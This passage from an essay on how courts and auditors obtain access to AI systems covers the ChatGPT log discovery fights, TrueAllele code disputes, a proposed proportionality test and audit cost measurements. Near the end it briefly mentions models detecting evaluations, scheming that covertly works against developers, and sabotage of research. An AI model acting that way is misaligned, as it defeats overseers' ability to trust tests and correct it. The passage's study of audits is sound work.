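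On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the orders. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes his ruling as a guide to how courts weigh users' privacy against relevance. Stein had to decide only whether Wang had made a clear error, and he found none, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. His ruling therefore supports the balance she struck less strongly than a fresh weighing would have. Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026) reports that he also rejected the argument that she should have chosen the least burdensome option.

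That last point is consistent with Rule 26(b)(2)(C), which bars discovery when a less burdensome source would supply the same information, because OpenAI's search would not have done so. Even if 99.99 percent of the sample was irrelevant, as many as 2,000 conversations were still relevant, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find them.

The safeguards then led to a separate dispute. OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million conversations that Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). A producing party that controls the privacy filter can remove useful evidence along with users' private information, and an outsider may have trouble telling whether it has.

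In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after agreeing on a way to de-identify them. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order. These 88 million logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The first sample might therefore not be enough, however large it was, because recent records can be poor evidence of how a system behaved before its developer changed it.

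### How large a sample has to be

Wang borrowed part of her reasoning from *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of training its model Claude on their song lyrics. The parties there also needed to know how often the model reproduced protected text, and they disagreed over how many prompts and outputs to sample.

Judge Susan van Keulen used Cochran's formula, a standard way of choosing a sample size. In its basic form it is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the expected rate of the behavior, *e* is the acceptable margin of error and *z* depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95 percent). When the behavior is rare, the margin of error must be small compared with the rate for the estimate to be useful, so the required sample is very large. The sample in *Concord* was 5 million records, enough for a behavior that occurred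 once in 100,000 records to appear about fifty times.

A second question was whether the publishers could see the whole sample. In August 2025 van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce all 5 million records. She recognized that the publishers needed to review them privately and effectively, and thought a compromise Anthropic had proposed largely met that need. OpenAI had repeatedly cited van Keulen's use of Cochran's formula to support its own sampling plan, so Wang asked why van Keulen's later order to produce the full sample was not just as instructive.

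The formula assumes that every record had an equal chance of selection. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that it substituted other logs for millions that the plaintiffs had requested. If they are right, the 20 million conversations might not represent the rest, and a larger sample from the same pool would not fix that.

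### What OpenAI could search

OpenAI based its claims of burden largely on what it said its systems could not do. The publishers could not check this directly, so they questioned a witness. A company that is a party must choose someone to testify on its behalf and prepare that person to share what the company knows. OpenAI chose an employee, Vincent Monaco, to testify about regurgitation and an internal effort called Project Giraffe.

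In April, Wang (2026) found in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* that Monaco was not prepared. He had spent two to five hours preparing and had spoken only to the lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times in his answers, and OpenAI's counsel objected more than 200 times. Wang scheduled another three and a half hours of questioning and postponed a decision on sanctions.

The second session took place on April 8. The News Plaintiffs say it revealed that OpenAI had always been able to search its training data and logs for their articles, and had begun doing so before the first of them sued. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, including by finding that the logs show substantial regurgitation and by barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The plaintiffs' claims are allegations, and many of the key passages in their motion are redacted. OpenAI replied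 in August that the News Plaintiffs were mischaracterizing events and complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Whichever side is right, it took a long time to test a factual claim that OpenAI's engineers could presumably have settled in a day. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in the process. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. Few plaintiffs, and even fewer auditors, could sustain that effort and expense. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,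 US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### The limits on datasets in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Authors who sued Meta over the training of its Llama models got less of the data. According to Cen and colleagues, the California court ordered Meta to produce datasets it had used after the main training run to teach the models how to handle intellectual property. The court refused, on proportionality grounds, to make Meta produce the raw material it had drawn those datasets from, which was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Meta also withheld the proportions in which it had mixed its training data, which it regards as a competitive secret.

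The distinction is sensible, because the data used to train a model is better evidence about the model than the much larger collection it was selected from. But an objection based on size favors the developers with the largest collections, and it doesn't help a plaintiff who wants to know how the developer acquired the data.

That question was important in *Kadrey* because the authors accused Meta of using pirated libraries of books. Meta's corporate witnesses denied that certain logs of downloads from one such library existed, but Meta produced them in April 2025. The authors learned of an internal database recording approvals for the use of pirated libraries only because a document Meta had produced contained a link to it. In November 2025, the court ordered Meta to search that database. Nobody could have weighed the burden of that search against its benefit earlier, because the authors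 did not know the database existed.

### The Catch-22 over access

Cen and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern. A party asking for access has to show why it needs the evidence, but often cannot do so without the evidence, and so doesn't get access. They call this a "Catch-22" and describe the result as the privatization of proof, because a private company controls both the evidence and what a party needs to justify a request for it.

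The clearest examples from Cen and colleagues concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors rely on its results, and defendants have asked for the source code to look for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

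In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reversed a trial judge's order to disclose TrueAllele's source code. It reasoned that published articles, patents and validation studies already described the method. The defense had also filed a declaration showing a good understanding of how TrueAllele works, and the court counted this against the request because someone with that understanding seemed to need the code less. But code can implement a sound method incorrectly, and an article about the method will not reveal the error.

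A New Jersey appeals court decided the other way in *State v. Pickett* in 2021 and ordered the prosecution's side to produce the code under a protective order. The court noted that the developer's founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in support of the program, and that 35 of 36 validation studies came from his company or from law enforcement. Unlike the *Chubbs* court, it also had evidence of a hidden flaw in a similar program, FST. A judge in an earlier federal prosecution had ordered disclosure of FST's code, and experts who examined it found that it left out some of the genetic data, an undocumented choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defense in *Pickett* could cite this flaw only because the federal judge had granted access without such an example.

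All 24 proceedings concern one product, and later courts often relied on earlier rulings, a practice that the *Pickett* court compared to a house of cards. The figure of 21 out of 24 is therefore better thought of as a few decisions that many courts repeated than as a tally of independent judgments. The proceedings are also criminal cases, mostly in state courts, where Rule 26 of the civil rules does not apply. The dispute is usually about whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit, or whether the defendant can properly confront a witness, and judges do not have to apply the six factors. Rule 26 also did not govern *State v. Loomis*, a state criminal case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to use a secret risk score at sentencing, or *Mehrara v. Canada*, a foreign case on software that helps officials process visa applications. Still, people facing prison often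 received less access than newspapers suing over copyright.

Rule 26 does govern discovery in the federal civil cases that Cen and colleagues studied, and there the results are more mixed. The following six cases show the position as their review describes it:

| Case | System | Plaintiffs obtained | Plaintiffs did not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | Scores used to dismiss teachers | Part of the source code, for an expert under a protective order | Enough to reproduce any teacher's score |
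| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Tool for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets in Idaho | Methods, training data, weights and results for each person | Accuracy and bias tests, which the state had never run |
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Screening of tenants for criminal records | Settings, training materials and overall flagging rates | Source code, or a breakdown of results by race |
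| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Predictions about care after a hospital stay | Documents on the tool's design, purpose and use | Data, rules and source code |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Screening of job applicants | Workday's agreement to produce one model's training data and documents on how the screening works | Internal audit documents and records of who applied |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Routing of insurance claims | About 14,700 pages, confirming nearly two dozen tools | Data on individual claims, so far |

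Plaintiffs have generally had more success obtaining documents about a system's purpose than obtaining its code. *K.W.* shows that a court can order disclosure of nearly everything, but in two of the six cases the most useful evidence may not exist. Idaho had never tested its budget tool for accuracy or bias, and the court in *Mobley* accepted Workday's statement that it had no evaluation data. A party to a lawsuit mostly collects records that someone else chose to make, whereas an auditor can test a tool for bias and, with good enough access, may need fewer of the developer's documents.

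The Houston case shows that code alone can also be insufficient. The program calculated every teacher's score jointly with all the others, so an expert who wanted to check one score needed the data on everyone. The court declined to force the vendor to release its secrets. It suggested that the proper remedy was to stop using an unverifiable algorithm for high-stakes decisions, and the school district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. A regulator or customer could use the same remedy against a developer that refuses an audit, without having to win an argument about access.

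*Huskey* illustrates the warning about phased discovery. Witnesses declined to answer detailed questions about the tools because those questions fell outside the first phase. State Farm then asked the court to move straight to deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, based only on evidence from the first phase. The court refused and ordered discovery to continue. If it had agreed, the plaintiffs would have lost the argument because they lacked evidence they had been told to wait for.

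Cen and colleagues started from cases they already knew, a casebook, and news reports, and then followed citations. This method tends to turn up hard-fought disputes, so their review cannot show how often the Catch-22 decides a case. It does show how the problem arises, and the OpenAI litigation suggests that it is less severe when the plaintiff can query the system. Anyone can type a prompt into ChatGPT, so the Times could attach examples of regurgitation to its complaint and use them to justify asking for more. A rejected job applicant cannot query the employer's screening tool. Basic black-box access could give an outsider enough initial evidence to make a specific request, and it places little burden on the developer. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for access that compares each request with the minimum a claim requires.

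### When generative AI does the reviewing

Generative AI is also used in discovery to sort ordinary documents. On June 30, 2026, in the antitrust case *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the federal court for Northern California rejected the argument that a producing party's complaint about the cost of review carries less weight if software can read large volumes of e-mail cheaply.

LinkedIn planned to narrow its employees' files with 25 search strings and then use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to decide which of the remaining documents it had to produce. The plaintiffs wanted it to run the tool on all the files from the 19 employees involved. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to require this. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she treated the tool like older document review software, which courts had already allowed parties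 to use after an initial keyword search. The plaintiffs had not shown that LinkedIn's search strings were too narrow.

LinkedIn would also have had to pay to process and host the files before the tool could start reading them, and the files of just two of the 19 employees came to about 800 gigabytes. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, conclude that AI should make discovery more efficient without enlarging its scope. They are lawyers writing for companies under investigation. In the language they quote from the opinion, Beeler found only that this particular demand was disproportionate on the facts in front of her. Where the data is already processed and stored, as a developer's own logs may be, a large fall in the cost of reading it should lower the burden and could justify a wider request.

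Beeler also denied the plaintiffs' request that LinkedIn disclose figures on how well the tool worked, such as the elusion estimate, which is the share of relevant documents among those the review set aside. Courts disfavor such "discovery on discovery" unless the requesting party can identify a specific deficiency in what it received, and Beeler did not count the size of the document collection as one. The rule spares courts long arguments about method, but the undisclosed figures are what would reveal a deficiency. The rule would be a poor one for AI audits, because if a developer uses a model to search its records, the error rate of that search determines how far the auditor can rely on a finding that nothing is there.

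### Disclosure under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union deals differently with defendants who hold the evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets people claim compensation for injuries and certain other damage caused by defective products. It covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, so courts have not yet been able to apply it to an AI system.

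Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is "necessary and proportionate". To decide this, the court considers the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and in particular the protection of trade secrets. The directive has no list like the six factors in Rule 26, and it leaves much of the procedure to national law, so the same request could have different outcomes in Germany and Spain.

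If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, and the defendant then has to prove otherwise. This presumption is the main novelty for an American reader. An American court may also treat disputed facts as established when a party disobeys a discovery order, as Wang reminded OpenAI. But that sanction is discretionary, and judges use it reluctantly and usually after a long fight, whereas the European presumption is the stated consequence of not disclosing. A developer can still withhold the evidence if it values its secrets more than the case.

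The presumption reduces the Catch-22 but does not remove it, because a claimant who cannot make the claim plausible never gets disclosure. Article 10 offers some further help to a claimant who, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty proving the claim because the product is technically complex. If the claimant shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, the court must presume so. Someone injured by an opaque AI system could therefore in principle win without proving what went wrong inside it.

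## A proposed test for access to AI systems

Cen and colleagues, whose review of AI lawsuits described the Catch-22, also propose a three-part test to resolve it. The test is probably the closest anyone has come to turning proportionality into a working rule for access to AI systems. It is meant for pretrial disputes in which a party needs documents, testing or expert access before it can make its case. Judges could adopt it without any change to the federal rules, much as Scheindlin's seven factors in *Zubulake* organized existing doctrine into a framework later courts could reuse.

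### The three steps

In Step 1, the judge compares the two sides' resources in seven categories: the model, data, documentation, logs of how people have used the system, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure such as testing tools. The request fails as unnecessary if the requesting party could prove its claim with what it already has. It also fails as irrelevant if that party could not prove the claim even with everything the developer has.

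Including computing power and expertise on the list helps when the records a plaintiff needs do not exist. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho had no bias tests to hand over, but a plaintiff with all of the state's resources could have run them, so the lack of records would not have ended the matter under Step 1.

The relevance check is hard to apply because whether a party "could prove" a claim with more access depends on whether the claim is true, which the lawsuit is supposed to determine. A sensible judge would probably ask whether having the same access as the developer would let the party prove or disprove the claim.

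Step 2 contains the formula. The judge first works out the minimal access that would let the requesting party reproduce the elements of its legal claim, meaning the facts it has to establish to win. The judge then estimates a benefit and a risk for this baseline, and another benefit and risk for the access actually requested. The request passes if

*B*/*R* ≥ *b*/*r*

where *B* and *R* are the benefit and risk of the requested access, and *b* and *r* are those of the baseline. Benefit is what the requesting party would have to spend to replicate the access for itself. Risk is what the developer could lose by granting the access, weighted by how likely the loss is. A request for the baseline itself always passes, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. The baseline is therefore a guaranteed minimum for anyone who gets through Step 1.

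In Step 3, the developer can propose an alternative, such as different materials, a secure testing environment or disclosure in phases. The alternative must be functionally equivalent for what the requesting party wants to prove, and it must not lower the benefit-to-risk ratio. A developer that puts secrecy first can refuse access and accept an adverse inference about the evidence it withholds.

Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out a general exception for business confidentiality because they think such exceptions tend to negate the right of access. Under their test, a trade secret counts as a risk in Step 2 and as a reason to offer an alternative in Step 3, but a developer can't refuse access just by invoking one.

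### A publisher and a language model

Their main example resembles the *New York Times* case. A publisher has saved several outputs in which a language model reproduced large parts of its paywalled articles. The developer replies that the model predicted likely wording from similar news reports and did not copy anything. The publisher easily satisfies Step 1 because it has only its articles and the outputs, while the developer has everything else.

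The baseline in Step 2 is enough access to query all the relevant models and reproduce the publisher's articles systematically, including articles that the original complaint did not mention. The publisher may ask for more, with varying prospects:

- A request to search the training data might fail if the developer shows a serious risk to its business, though Cen and colleagues think the risk is low because the data amounts to something like a billion books.
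- A request for a full copy of the training data, or for the model's weights, would probably fail.
- A request for user logs with identifying details removed might pass. The logs would help to show how widely the model had distributed the articles, or whether people were using it as a substitute for the newspaper.

The publisher could also ask to query several models of similar size, some released before an article appeared and some after. If only the later models can reproduce the article, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. The developer might answer that it has retired the older models and that running them again would be very expensive. In Step 3, it could instead offer a search of the training data for the publisher's web addresses or for exact strings of words, even if the publisher's own request for that search would have failed in Step 2. That makes some sense, because a developer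 that volunteers a form of access shows that it doesn't consider the risk very high.

In a second example, an automated screening system has rejected a job applicant, who alleges that it disproportionately rejects people from her protected group. Her baseline is the ability to query the system, information on how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of past applications. If she wants to submit pairs of nearly identical applications, the employer may answer that the software belongs to a vendor and that the version that rejected her has since been replaced. The employer could then offer a review by a neutral expert or a controlled analysis of past applicants' data. A request for the source code or the weights would likely fail in Step 2.

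### The trouble with comparing ratios

Suppose the baseline has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, and a wider request has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20. The ratio of benefit to risk falls from 10 to 5, so the judge would reject the wider request, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by 80, compared with 9 for the baseline.

This is because, if the wider access includes the baseline, it adds a benefit of *B* − *b* and a risk of *R* − *r*, and the inequality holds exactly when (*B* − *b*)/(*R* − *r*) ≥ *b*/*r*. The added risk must therefore bring at least as much benefit per unit, on average, as the baseline risk did. In the example, 19 more units of risk would have to bring 190 more units of benefit, but they bring only 90. A test that only required the added benefit to exceed the added risk would have accepted anything above 19. Wider requests will often fail the stricter condition,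 because the first bit of access tends to be the most useful. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports diminishing returns to model access in some of its experiments, and also that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

The ratio also makes wider access harder to get when the baseline is safe. If the baseline's risk in the example falls from 1 to 0.1, its ratio rises to 100, and a request with a risk of 20 now needs a benefit of 2,000. For a public chatbot, which anyone can query, the baseline risk is close to zero, so hardly any request for wider access could pass. A developer could also raise the threshold by making basic access more secure, although better security is otherwise desirable.

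The test can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the baseline has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 20, for a ratio of 0.5. A wider request with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 150 has a ratio of about 0.67 and passes, although its risk exceeds its benefit by 50. Cen and colleagues can defend the baseline by arguing that the law has already recognized the claim, so a plaintiff should get enough access to pursue it even when that is risky. That argument less clearly justifies the extra 130 units of risk.

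The paper says that Step 2 "almost literally maps to a quantitative test of proportionality." It seems to map to only one part of that test. The formula omits the importance of the issues, the amount in controversy and the parties' resources, all of which are factors under Rule 26.

The threshold is the same for a dispute over $5,000 as for one over $5 billion. The measure of risk is also incomplete, because it includes only the developer's potential losses. In the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, users were the most exposed, but their loss of privacy would count only to the extent that it hurt OpenAI.

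### Replication cost and the value of evidence

Under Rule 26, the likely benefit of a demand is the value of the evidence it is expected to produce, which replication cost does not measure. A huge collection of web pages would be very expensive to reassemble even if nothing in it bears on the claim. An internal record of who approved the use of pirated books may decide a case, but an outsider could not replicate it at any price.

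The measure can also make the formula depend only on the probability of a leak. Suppose it would cost *V* to build a model like the developer's, and that a leak of the weights would cost the developer about the same amount. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the benefit of access to the weights is *V* and the risk is *pV*, so the ratio is 1/*p*, regardless of the model's value or what the weights might reveal. When Cen and colleagues predict that a request for the weights would fail because it adds too little benefit, they seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of "benefit" rather than their own definition.

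They give two reasons for the definition. First, nobody can determine in advance how likely the access is to prove the claim, since that is central to the outcome of the suit. Second, Step 3 keeps access minimal, which indirectly corrects for an inflated benefit. The first reason is persuasive, because judges struggle to value evidence that nobody has seen, whereas an engineer can estimate the price of computing power or a dataset beforehand. But an easy estimate is of limited use if it measures the wrong thing, and the second reason holds only if the developer has a good alternative to offer.

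The best reply to the numerical objection is that the test aims for the least access sufficient for the claim, not the greatest net gain. If the baseline is enough to prove the claim, the other 90 units of benefit are irrelevant to the lawsuit, and a judge should not expose the developer's secrets to obtain them. Civil discovery is not a general inquiry into a company, and this limit discourages fishing expeditions.

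The reply succeeds when the baseline is sufficient, but the publisher example shows that it may not be. The publisher can reproduce its articles by querying the models, but it also has to rebut the explanation that the models were only predicting likely wording. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline does not depend on this second goal. If the rebuttal requires a search of the training data, a low ratio could block access to the one piece of evidence that would settle the case.

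A better version of Step 2 would drop the ratio. The judge would identify the packages of access that could answer the disputed question, choose the least risky one, and then consider whether even that risk is excessive given what is at stake. This keeps the commitment to minimal access and makes the importance of the issues count again, but it requires the judgment that the formula was meant to replace.

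### Audits as hypothesis tests

In a lawsuit, the elements of the claim determine what the evidence has to show. An auditor usually has no such list, and often there is no past harm to reproduce. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) had already suggested another starting point, which is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. This statistical procedure begins with a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

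The auditor first needs a requirement precise enough to test, such as a stated limit on the difference between a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women. The auditor then chooses whether to presume that the system complies or that it doesn't. The auditor has to produce the evidence to overturn a presumption of compliance, while the developer has to produce it if the presumption is noncompliance.

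A rule might bar a model from revealing personal information in more than 1 percent of its answers to a certain kind of question. If the true rate were 5 percent, an auditor who could ask only 20 questions would still get 20 answers with no personal information about 36 percent of the time, and an auditor who presumed compliance would then have no grounds to fail the model. An auditor who presumed noncompliance would need 299 clean answers in a row to clear the model with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing one that exceeds the limit. The developer would then have a reason to allow more questions, whereas a presumption of compliance gives it a reason to allow fewer.

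New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, illustrates the problem with leaving the default unspecified. The city's rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis or the period the data must cover. Cen and Alur point out that an employer who benefits from a presumption of compliance has an incentive to release as little data as possible. A significant result can also only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so if a tool is presumed fair and is in fact fair, no amount of data will make that finding statistically significant.

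Once the auditor has settled the requirement, the default and the tolerable error rates, the amount of evidence needed is a statistical question. The kind of access needed also depends on what the auditor is willing to assume. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum in any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system, whereas the same training data or design can produce models that behave quite differently. They see no clear need for more under the New York law if the auditor knows the applicants' characteristics, since the law concerns the tool's effects and not its workings. An audit of whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model may require more than black-box access.

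Some of their confidence in black-box testing is harder to justify now. They wrote that its results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, although they also listed manipulation as an unsolved problem. Goyal and colleagues note that models have since become increasingly able to detect evaluations. The 299 clean answers may therefore show only how a model behaves when it is being tested.

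If auditors presume non-compliance, some compliant systems will fail because their developers lack the data to show compliance, and that burden may be heaviest for small developers. A presumption of compliance produces false alarms when an audit tests many requirements at once. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a fully compliant system has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. Some questions, such as whether managers overrode a safety objection before a release, aren't about rates.

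The main lesson for audit scope is that one cannot decide how much access is enough without specifying what the auditor is testing and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The requirement itself has to come from outside the statistics, and a statute is the most obvious source.

### A statutory duty as the baseline

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance with the AI Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. This condition closely resembles the necessity check in Step 1. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

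*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation." Access can extend to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The article on access contains no formula for weighing these demands against the developer's risk. The purpose of the evaluation sets the scope, so the limits on access depend heavily on how precisely the Commission states that purpose.

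A duty to publish a particular document is easy to use as a baseline, since the auditor needs the document and perhaps the records behind it. But Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, without requiring that earlier information be insufficient. A purpose that broad could justify almost any access, so the baseline is least helpful in the investigations where the most intrusive requests are likely.

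### A published safety commitment

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies with such a framework in May 2025 and examined how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. A reviewer might turn the framework into a list of specific controls and look for evidence of each. The evidence can range from organization charts and public documents, through internal reports and staff interviews, to the company's code and monitoring systems.

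The company's framework gives the auditor a definite baseline, and the company can hardly call it unreasonable to check a promise it chose to make. If the company promises to run a certain test before every release, the auditor needs the test results, the release dates and some way to confirm that the company released the same model it tested, but not a general right to inspect the weights.

The weakness is that the developer writes the standard. Homewood and colleagues restrict their proposal to compliance with a framework and leave out its adequacy, meaning whether it would keep the risks acceptable. A company can therefore comply fully with a weak framework, and it could reduce its exposure to audits by making vaguer promises. Some frameworks also define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so an auditor might have to investigate other companies to find out whether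 this one had complied.

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, combines a company's own commitments with a statutory duty. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that leading developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and have independent auditors confirm that they comply with their own standards. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the annual audits begin on January 1, 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer of that size can no longer avoid the audit by declining to make a commitment, though it still has considerable freedom over what the commitment says.

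A company's promise to hire an auditor is much less useful than a promise the auditor can verify. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Their deadline for minimum internal standards for technical safety controls is a month later, so the auditors may be hired before the standards they would most naturally apply are in place.

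### A claim in the safety argument

The closest substitute for a legal claim is probably a specific claim in a safety case, a structured argument in which a developer uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify such claims, with access proportional to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it is meant to provide. At the lowest of the paper's four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they check most or all parts of the safety case and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. The assurance level describes in words how sure the auditors must be, much as the error rate in a hypothesis test does with a number.

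Suppose a developer claims that its model could not help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack even if every safeguard failed. The auditor can query the public version, but a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. The auditor therefore cannot test the claim with existing access but could with the access the developer has. The least risky access that would suffice might be permission to query a version without safeguards and to train it further, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A copy of the training data would add little. The developer could offer to host the tests on its own premises, as long as it could not watch or influence them. If the developer instead claimed that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, the auditor would naturally start by querying the public version.

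The burden of proof also sensibly falls on the developer, who is asserting that the system is safe, so a claim the auditor cannot check remains unproven. Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Such an inference can make a developer lose a lawsuit, but in an audit it has consequences only if a regulator, customer or investor acts on the auditor's report.

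A safety case can still leave out the most important risk. If a developer never discusses whether its model might sabotage the company's research, the auditor has no claim about sabotage to test. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having auditors also judge the company against regulations and industry best practice. A statute could go further and list the risks that every safety case must cover. The developer would then have to make a claim about each risk, and the auditor could ask for the least intrusive access needed to test that claim.

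## Measuring what an audit costs and what it finds out

To choose the least intrusive access that is sufficient, a developer and an auditor need to know how much burden each option would impose and how much it would improve the audit's findings. Courts estimate both mostly from what the parties tell them. Researchers have begun to measure some of these burdens and benefits for AI audits. The exposure of secrets, which developers often object to most, may be among the easier burdens to reduce.

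### The parts of the burden

It helps to split an audit's burden into computing, staff time, delay, exposure of trade secrets, and risks to privacy and security, because these burdens fall on different people.

A test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 involved most of these costs. The auditor was AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who is first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. An outside tester normally sends its questions to the developer's servers in readable form, and if the developer trained on them, the model's scores would mean little. Google DeepMind (2026) compares the problem to students seeing an exam in advance. The tester could instead run the model on its own machines, but the developer would have to hand over the weights.

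The pilot avoided both by using a secure enclave, a part of a computer where the hardware encrypts memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run, and then the encrypted questions and weights went into the enclave. Under the design, code that one side wants to keep secret can call only functions on an agreed list, none of which has a route to the network. The pilot met this condition only in part. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report.

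Computing was the smaller expense. The secure setup adds less than 5 percent to the computing a test needs, a figure the project's technical report takes from Nvidia's measurements of its H100 chips. A test that used $1 million of computing would cost less than $50,000 more. The developer often bears the cost of the computing itself, too. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This free use presumably costs the developers less than their list price, so a developer that claims computing as a burden should state its own cost instead of the list price.

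Staff time was the larger expense, and according to the technical report most of it went into legal agreements and code review. Google could have let AVERI inspect all the code by running the model entirely on open-source components, but that turned out to require too much engineering work. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all of the proprietary code or hold all of it to the agreed list. In effect, the two sides made their own proportionality decision that full verification was not worth the engineering work.

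Some of this work only has to be done once. The software that ran the pilot took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors to develop, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Later audits can reuse it, and probably much of the contract language too, so the cost of a developer's first audit is a poor estimate of what later ones will cost. An audit can also take little of the auditor's time. Goyal and colleagues mention an outside investigation at OpenAI that took three researchers six days.

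Delay can be the largest cost of an audit, because a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales to its competitors. The length of the delay depends heavily on when the audit takes place. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has proposed that outsiders examine training runs while they are in progress. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that such an assessment runs in parallel with training and never holds up a release. The drawback is that the model will still change after the auditor examines it. But Apollo expects the signs of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, to appear partway through training and sometimes to vanish from the final version. If so, auditing during training is a better way to detect scheming as well as a way to avoid delay. If an audit finds a serious defect, the developer should not count the weeks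 spent fixing it as a burden of the audit, because the defect caused that delay.

Even black-box access puts trade secrets at some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. But an auditor's queries add almost nothing to that risk if anyone can already query the model.

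Deeper access exposes more, but how much more depends on where the auditor works. Apollo would need models' unedited reasoning in bulk, which could reveal a lot about how a company trains them. It proposes to read the reasoning on machines the developer controls, with limits on how much data can leave those machines. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues similarly for letting evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, since the company can then apply stronger security controls. An auditor who sees a lot of material on the developer's premises may be less of a risk than one who takes a small amount off-site. Some risk remains because people remember what they learn, and a confidentiality agreement can only deter them from using it.

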